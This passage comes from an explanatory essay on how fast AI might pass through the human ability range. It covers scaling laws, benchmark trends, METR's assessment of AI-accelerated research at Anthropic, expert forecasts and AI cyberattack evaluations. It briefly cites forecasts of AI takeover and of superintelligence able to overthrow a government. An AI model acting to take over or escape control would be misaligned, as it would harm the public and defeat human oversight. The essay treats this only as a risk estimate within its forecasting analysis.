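The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten events. In its 2020 summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts warned that much of the data was somewhat unreliable and that the method required many judgment calls, but it expected the broad picture to hold.

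These numbers overstate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts mostly studied cases that people had suggested as likely jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 that seemed to have had big jumps. If a third of those held up under closer study, 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, would have had a large, robust jump. Even that figure may be too high, according to the essay.

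Jumps on this scale are rare, but a much smaller one could carry AI through the human range. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a single model that crossed a 30-point human range would skip only about two years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump. The history of technology makes it unlikely that AI will gain a century of progress overnight, but it is much weaker evidence against a jump of two or three years.

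### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

The strongest evidence for smooth progress in language models comes from *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error on text falls steadily as training compute grows:

error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11 percent. Some trends of this kind held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a better way to divide compute between model size and data, and their curves were smooth too.

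But prediction error does not show what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which smaller models scored about the same as guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 60 to 80 to 90 percent, its score rises from 8 to 33 to 59 percent. If it got credit for each correct digit, the improvement would look much smoother. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the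 apparently sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

Changing the score does not make the practical effect less sudden, though. A bank cannot use a program that gets only four of a payment's digits right. Scoring also does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scores.

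Later work found that chance can also create apparent jumps. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models on the same task many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Some models learned the task well, while others of the same size hardly learned it. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model of each size could easily have seen a sudden leap. AI companies usually train only one model at their largest size, so they could mistake luck for a threshold.

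### The ECI trend

General ability, as the ECI measures it, has risen in small steps since late 2024. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. A typical record beat the previous one by about two points. The largest step, from o1-mini to o1, was six points, or about five months of progress at the current pace.

The clearest break in the ECI came when reasoning models first appeared. Extending the earlier trend to September 2024 gives a score of about 132.6, while the new trend starts at 137.3. That jump of a little under five points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The change in slope mattered more, because at 14 points a year instead of 6, AI gains another five points over the old trend roughly every seven months.

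Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on machine learning problems that models had only five attempts to solve without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

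The estimated date of the break depends on the method. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Companies changed several things around the same time, including how much they used reinforcement learning and how long models worked on each problem, so the break may have had more than one cause.

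In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The trend fitted to data up to June predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. The record is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the expected range. This could be the start of another acceleration, but one high score is weak evidence for that, and several records in a row near the top of the range would be much stronger.

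### How steady improvement can bring sudden success

Even if ability rises steadily, AI can go from almost always failing at a long task to almost always succeeding. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is *p*^*n*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
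| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement in reliability from 95 to 99.9 percent per step would be hard to notice in a short conversation. On a task with 100 steps, it would turn a system that nobody would use into one that a company might leave to work alone.

But this change takes time. To go from succeeding on 10 percent of attempts to 90 percent, an AI has to make mistakes about 22 times less often per step, however many steps the task has. In this simple model, halving the error rate doubles the length of task that AI can complete half the time. If that length doubles every four and a half months, the average pace of METR's time horizons from 2023 to early 2026, the change takes about 20 months. It looks sudden if developers release only a couple of models in that time, or if customers wait until AI is right nine times out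 of ten before they use it. An AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes would also depend less on getting every step right.

Results on one hacking test changed abruptly between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

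OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, less than five months before the institute published these results. GPT-6 Astra scores about eight points higher on the ECI, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent pace. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

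The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards were off, the network had no security team, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result also comes from a single network, so it may depend as much on where that network's hard parts were as on the models' abilities.

Other hacking tests show a much more gradual improvement between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

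| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks from start to finish | 27% | 59% |

In the simple model of steps, going from 27 to 59 percent means making about 2.5 times fewer mistakes per step. The same improvement would raise a 5 percent chance of success on Zero Energy to only about 30 percent. Fewer small mistakes therefore probably don't explain the whole gain. It is more likely that Zero Energy included at least one step that GPT-5.6 Sol could rarely or never do and that GPT-6 Astra could do reliably.

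Such a jump is hard to distinguish from faster steady progress while it is happening. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin, and it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a one-time jump.

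### The same effect in the economy

Economic output can also seem to jump when AI grows at a steady rate, as an earlier example showed. This table follows the total if people produce 100 units a year and AI output starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold a year:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
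| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

An economist who looked only at the total in year 1 would see an ordinary year, three years before output grew more than fivefold.

Whether such growth counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition depends on how fast AI output grows. If human output stays at 100 and AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when:

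AI output = 100 ÷ (*g* − 2)

If *g* is 3, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is 100. Total output has almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little human growth completes that doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If *g* is 10, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5, and the takeoff is fast.

A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, uses the threefold case and suggests that AI's economic output was already growing faster than that. Several things could still slow the takeoff. People and AI may produce more together than separately, so AI would raise output noticeably while it still needed people. Factories and other equipment would take time to build, and investment in AI could not keep growing so quickly once it was very large. But companies might use most of their AI for AI research. Far fewer people work in AI research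 than in the whole economy, so AI could overtake human researchers while its total output was still small.

The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent when Christiano wrote *Takeoff speeds*, but most of that probability is for cases close to the boundary. The reply gives a less than 10 percent chance that AI transforms the world with almost no warning, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Christiano, though the leading gradualist, gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

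### A new method that outruns the trend

The ECI, the scaling laws and METR's time horizons mainly track large language models, and a different method could make these trends irrelevant. Some researchers expect human-level AI to come from a method closer to how the brain learns, which would work out new ideas instead of drawing mainly on what people have written. They think such a method might do nothing impressive until it was nearly complete.

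If so, getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take very little work. If that work took 30 person-years of research, a team of 60 working in parallel could finish it in six months. Existing language models might help them finish sooner, and the data centers built for those models would be ready to run the resulting system.

The size of any jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that if general AI needs fewer than ten more, the last of them could account for a large part of the remaining progress. If it needs dozens, each would probably add a little to AI that was already useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has listed four that are still missing, including better language understanding and the ability to build on earlier learning. But these are broad, and each could require many smaller breakthroughs.

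Gradualists reply that a weak version of the new method would probably come first, and that developers would combine it with language models as soon as it helped. Early versions would also be inefficient, so a company might first need a huge data center to match people at some tasks, and only later do the same with far less computing power. For comparison, Go programs that learned by playing themselves needed roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human player. At the late-2026 pace of growth in effective compute, an increase of that size takes 10 to 18 months, though it could take much less if a company moved chips from other work.

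Combining methods might not work, however, because language models learn largely by imitating text, and a system that has to work things out for itself might learn less well if it also imitated people. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* also allows for the case described earlier, in which one missing part, such as long-term memory, holds AI back. Adding that part to existing models could easily be described as combining methods, but it could still cause a large jump.

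Reasoning models are the best recent example of developers adding a new method to existing systems, in this case ordinary language models. The first ones were only slightly better overall than the models they replaced, but the method then more than doubled the pace of progress on the ECI. A future method might also bring a small jump at first and faster progress afterwards. At 30 points a year, about twice the current pace, AI would cross a 30-point human range in one year without any large jump between models.

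A large jump would not necessarily mean a short takeoff, either. Language models might match professionals at most work but remain worse than the best experts for seven years, until a new method took AI past those experts in a few months. Takeoff would then have lasted most of a decade, and nearly all of the warning would have come before anyone knew how takeoff would end.

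## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason.

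Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

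METR relied on records and did not try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The records included the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model may help with research inside the company long before it is released, or even if it never is.

### How much faster

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of the pace since October 2025, compared with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

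| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

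dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new AECI trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. The same data also fit a different story quite well, in which Anthropic's models jumped when the larger Mythos models appeared and then improved at 1.63 times the old pace. This would make little difference to how long takeoff lasts. At the slower of the two new slopes, AI would gain 30 points in about 14 months instead of 12.

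A jump with no change of pace afterwards is harder to defend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the public models alone could support that reading, but that the internal models' scores rule it out. Those scores also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

All of these figures describe well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Such tasks leave out much of what makes a researcher or manager valuable, and earlier sections gave reasons to expect AI to improve more slowly at the other skills. METR considers the link between performance on these tasks and broader ability uncertain. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of the problems.

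METR reports that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can check the arithmetic behind the 1.9, but they have to rely on METR's account for much of the rest. METR adds that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the unredacted material was not decisive.

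### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

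Bot Mutiny reports that METR believes AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon could. The speed-up so far therefore comes mostly from people working faster with AI.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause, which is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were too weak. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The best models are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as one might expect if AI assistance had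 produced a second acceleration on top of the first.

This explanation fits the public record about as well as METR's does. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to prefer METR's explanation, but the reasons for its 80 percent figure are redacted. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be good evidence for METR's view, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models.

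The cause matters under Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- Overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
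- AI's automation of research is a plausible reason, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

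METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

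### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Researchers' work is only one input to AI progress, so their speed must much more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates the *labor uplift*, or how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, in three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute. Training compute did not speed up, so better software has to account for all the extra progress. If software normally adds *s* orders of magnitude of effective compute a year and training compute adds *c*, doubling the total requires:

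software speed-up = 2 + *c* ÷ *s*

Epoch AI's rates, 1.0 for software and 0.7 for training compute, give 2.7. Cotra herself estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that a steady rise in benchmark scores reflects steady growth in effective compute.

Next comes the compute that researchers need for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

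speed of software research ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. This gives labor and compute equal weight, which is a large assumption. For a speed-up of 2.5, equal weights imply 6 times the labor. If labor had two thirds of the weight, 4 times would be enough, and if it had only one third, researchers would need almost 16 times as much labor.

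The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Sustaining a doubled pace therefore takes more AI help each month than reaching it did. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift is now about 10, but calls substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

A tenfold uplift is like each researcher fitting ten days of reading, thinking, coding and meetings into every day. This differs from giving every researcher nine assistants, who would need managing and would get in each other's way.

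The result depends heavily on which of METR's figures one starts from. This table applies the first two steps to four of them, using Epoch AI's rates and assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration:

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest analysis of AECI) | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× (all developers included) | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 1.9× (main analysis) | 2.5× | 6.4× |
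| 2.9× (highest analysis) | 4.2× | 18× |

A modest disagreement about how to fit a trend line thus becomes more than a tenfold disagreement about how much AI helps researchers.

### What the staff report

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, according to Cotra, who finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate. But her estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one commenter dismissed an earlier median report of 2 times, citing a METR study in which people tended to overestimate AI's effect on their own work.

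Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) typically said that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to finish three reports in the time one used to take may not have needed the other two. If the 12 in Anthropic's figure refers to speed and the same ratio holds there, the work would be about 6 to 8 times as valuable.

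In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Outside estimates were much lower earlier in the year. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 a few months later. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. METR's result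 suggests that this forecast was too low, but it does not show that the staff were right in April, because AI improved a great deal between then and October.

Records of the work don't rely on memory, but they can overstate gains in productivity. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

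METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. The uplift is much smaller than eight because code is only one input to research. For example, if code contributes a third of the value of research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the code may not be as good as before. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic checks.

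More code also helps little if researchers run the wrong experiments. If AI chose experiments so well that each one became four times as informative, the effect under Cotra's formula would be the same as having four times the experiment compute, and software research would go twice as fast. Counts of merged code would not measure this gain.

Doubts about staff surveys and the quality of AI-written code do little to weaken METR's main estimate, because AECI measures the finished models, and useless code would not raise their scores. AECI can still mislead if Anthropic's models improve faster on benchmarks than at real work.

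### One year at double speed

AI can stay near human level for ten years only if progress slows, and at Anthropic it has sped up. How this affects the length of the stay depends on the years that follow. Suppose AI improves at twice the old pace during its first year in the human range. The middle column assumes that crossing the range would have taken five years at the old pace, slightly longer than the widest estimate in the earlier calculations implies. The last column assumes a range twice as wide.

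| Pace after the first year | Five years at the old pace | Ten years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace | 4 years | 9 years |
| Stays doubled | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Doubles again every year | 1.75 years | 2.5 years |
| Halves every year | AI never leaves the range | AI never leaves the range |

One year at double the old pace shortens the total by only a year if the speed-up then disappears. For the narrower range to take ten years in total, progress over the other nine would have to average a third of the old pace, or a sixth of the new one. One fast year cannot rule out such a sharp slowdown.

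The doubled pace also comes from only one company. If 1.4 times is a better figure for the industry and that speed-up lasts, AI would cross the narrower range in about three and a half years.

Whether the speed-up compounds matters most. Cotra expects researchers to get faster and faster as AI improves, and a simple extrapolation of that process leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure. He divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings reveal about each:

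- *Better AI supplies more research labor.* A moderate rise in ability brought a large increase in labor, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
- *More labor produces more research.* Labor sped progress up even though compute growth did not accelerate. This counts against the view that compute already holds research back so tightly that extra labor achieves little. Compute could still become the limit later, and some algorithms may be discovered or pay off only in larger training runs.
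- *More research produces better AI.* Some of the recent progress came from easier gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, so this link looks slightly stronger than before.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that acceleration afterward "still could go either way". If nostalgebraist is right that AI labor did not produce most of the speed-up, the first two links have been tested much less than Davidson assumes.

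*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it covers only one year of a takeoff that could last ten, and Anthropic redacted the details.

The next year of scores should help show whether Anthropic's pace is still increasing. If it stays at 29 points a year, the company's best model will gain about 29 AECI points by October 2027. If the pace doubles again, the gain will be closer to 58, as long as the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking the share of AI research done by AI. If that share keeps rising but models don't improve any faster, something other than labor, such as compute for experiments, is probably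 limiting progress.

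## What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

Most AI forecasts date a single milestone, which is not enough to show how long takeoff will last. Forecasts that date two milestones are more useful because the gap between them gives a duration. When a forecaster gives only an end date, the time from late 2026 to that date is a rough minimum for how long AI will stay near human level, since that period has probably already started.

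### About one to two years

The AI Futures Project, which estimates 18 months from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed, has published the most detailed case for a short takeoff. Behind its November forecast of SAR in 2027, and a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, are several ways in which Lifland and colleagues dated SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
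| Extend the growth in the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of the software feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

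The third method relies on a very steep trend. Patel notes that Anthropic reported Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Several of these extrapolations also don't account for progress accelerating further as AI takes over more of the work.

The team's forecasts moved a long way during the year. These are the median dates that two of its members gave for the Automated Coder:

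| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

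The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relied most on *coding uplift*, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. If the August uplift was only 1.2, near the figures from an earlier METR experiment, the same formula gives almost three years. Extrapolations from revenue and from time horizons produced similar dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo, though the same people had guessed the inputs to all three methods.

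METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

The August update also covers takeoff length in more detail than most forecasts. Its model does not include AI speeding up chip research and production, which Halstead thought would make takeoffs of more than five years from the Automated Coder to TED-AI quite unlikely. To allow for this, Halstead capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. Halstead also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

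Paul Christiano, the leading gradualist in the debate about jumps, now thinks takeoff could be very short. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that it could overthrow a government. He puts the risk of AI taking over within that year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast leaves about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year, so takeoff could still last several years.

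### A few years

Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. The 2030 date is no more than about four years from late 2026, and much of that time could pass before AI takes over AI research.

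Three AI researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, gave dates for two milestones that are especially relevant to how long AI might stay near human level. The first is AI that can do a month of ordinary office work like a remote employee. The second is AI that surpasses top experts at all computer-based work, including projects that take years. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) includes a summary, written by GPT-6 Astra, of the answers they gave Patel.

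| Researcher | Remote worker | Beyond the top experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | About 1 year | 3 to 4 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Millidge | About 3 years | About 5 years in fields that companies focus on, perhaps longer in others | 2 years or more |
| O'Neill | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 years | 3 to 9 years |

O'Neill expects a longer gap mainly because AI has limited memory and can consider only so much information at once. Schulman expects the first remote workers to be merely "okay", with uneven abilities that improve over time. All three gaps would probably be longer if they were measured from the point when AI matched ordinary professionals at most kinds of thinking.

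### A decade or more

Erdil (2025) argues in detail for slower change in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He says benchmarks do not show how close AI is to doing all remote work, so forecasters should look at revenue.

Erdil estimates that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year if it did all remote work, and asks when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. About 60 percent of American output goes to labor, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion, but other countries have fewer such jobs, which lowers it to about $20 trillion.

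Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance within ten. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, full automation would take seven or eight years from April 2025. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil assumed a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. The precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom crash.

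So far, revenue has not slowed as much as this argument suggests. In April 2025, Erdil put the whole AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If the earlier figure was about $30 billion, the industry's revenue at least tripled in 15 months. These are AI developers' revenues, so they do not test the Nvidia trend itself, but they measure more directly what customers pay for AI's work.

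Reaching $20 trillion from there would take another 200-fold increase. The date depends almost entirely on whether growth slows:

| Growth after July 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Tenfold for every 15 ECI points, with the ECI rising 14 points a year | About the start of 2029 |
| Threefold every year | 2031 |
| Twofold every year | 2034 |
| Threefold at first, with the growth rate falling 30 percent per doubling | About 2050 |

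The first row uses a relationship that the AI Futures Project found in the leading company's past revenue, though the project expects growth to slow. In the last row, Erdil's conclusion still holds with the 2026 figures if the slowdown he describes begins now. It may have already begun, since Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

Erdil also argued that revenue per chip had stayed at roughly $10,000 a year since 2023, even though AI had become far more capable. The 2026 figures fit this quite well. Based on Dylan Patel's estimate of their power supplies, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have about 9 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If they had half that many in July, each H100-equivalent brought in about $22,000 a year. Erdil's calculation spreads revenue over all the world's AI chips, which would make the figure much lower. Most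 revenue growth therefore still seems to come from adding chips.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software intelligence explosion. In a discussion hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance that such an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon, perhaps in 2027, and thinks today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for that much confidence, because the need for experiments and real-world data could slow AI progress. He expects rapid growth to come later, after AI has spread through the economy and helped expand the supply of chips and data.

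Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. If "full automation" means the same as in the earlier essay, the median has moved about five years closer in 19 months. It implies that AI would still fall short of people at some things for at least 13 more years.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, holds what he calls a moderate position. He expects AI to help sustain progress as the cost of each improvement rises, without setting off an intelligence explosion. He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow, that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and that limited resources and company politics will remain obstacles. Experiments might become ten times faster, but researchers would still need time to form hypotheses and explain results to each other. Lambert suspects that the culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies fear, but admits they may have made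 breakthroughs he does not know about.

Lambert thinks his view is close to that of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who expects no superintelligence within eight years. Ngo still expects change so fast that people who predicted early superintelligence will *feel* they were right.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Companies likewise have to turn AI models into reliable products, and customers have to change how they operate. This is mostly an argument about AI's effects, so it could be right even if AI's abilities pass through the human range in three years. But if AI can learn some skills only through real use, slow adoption would also limit how fast its abilities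 improve.

| Length | Who expects it | From and to |
|---|---|---|
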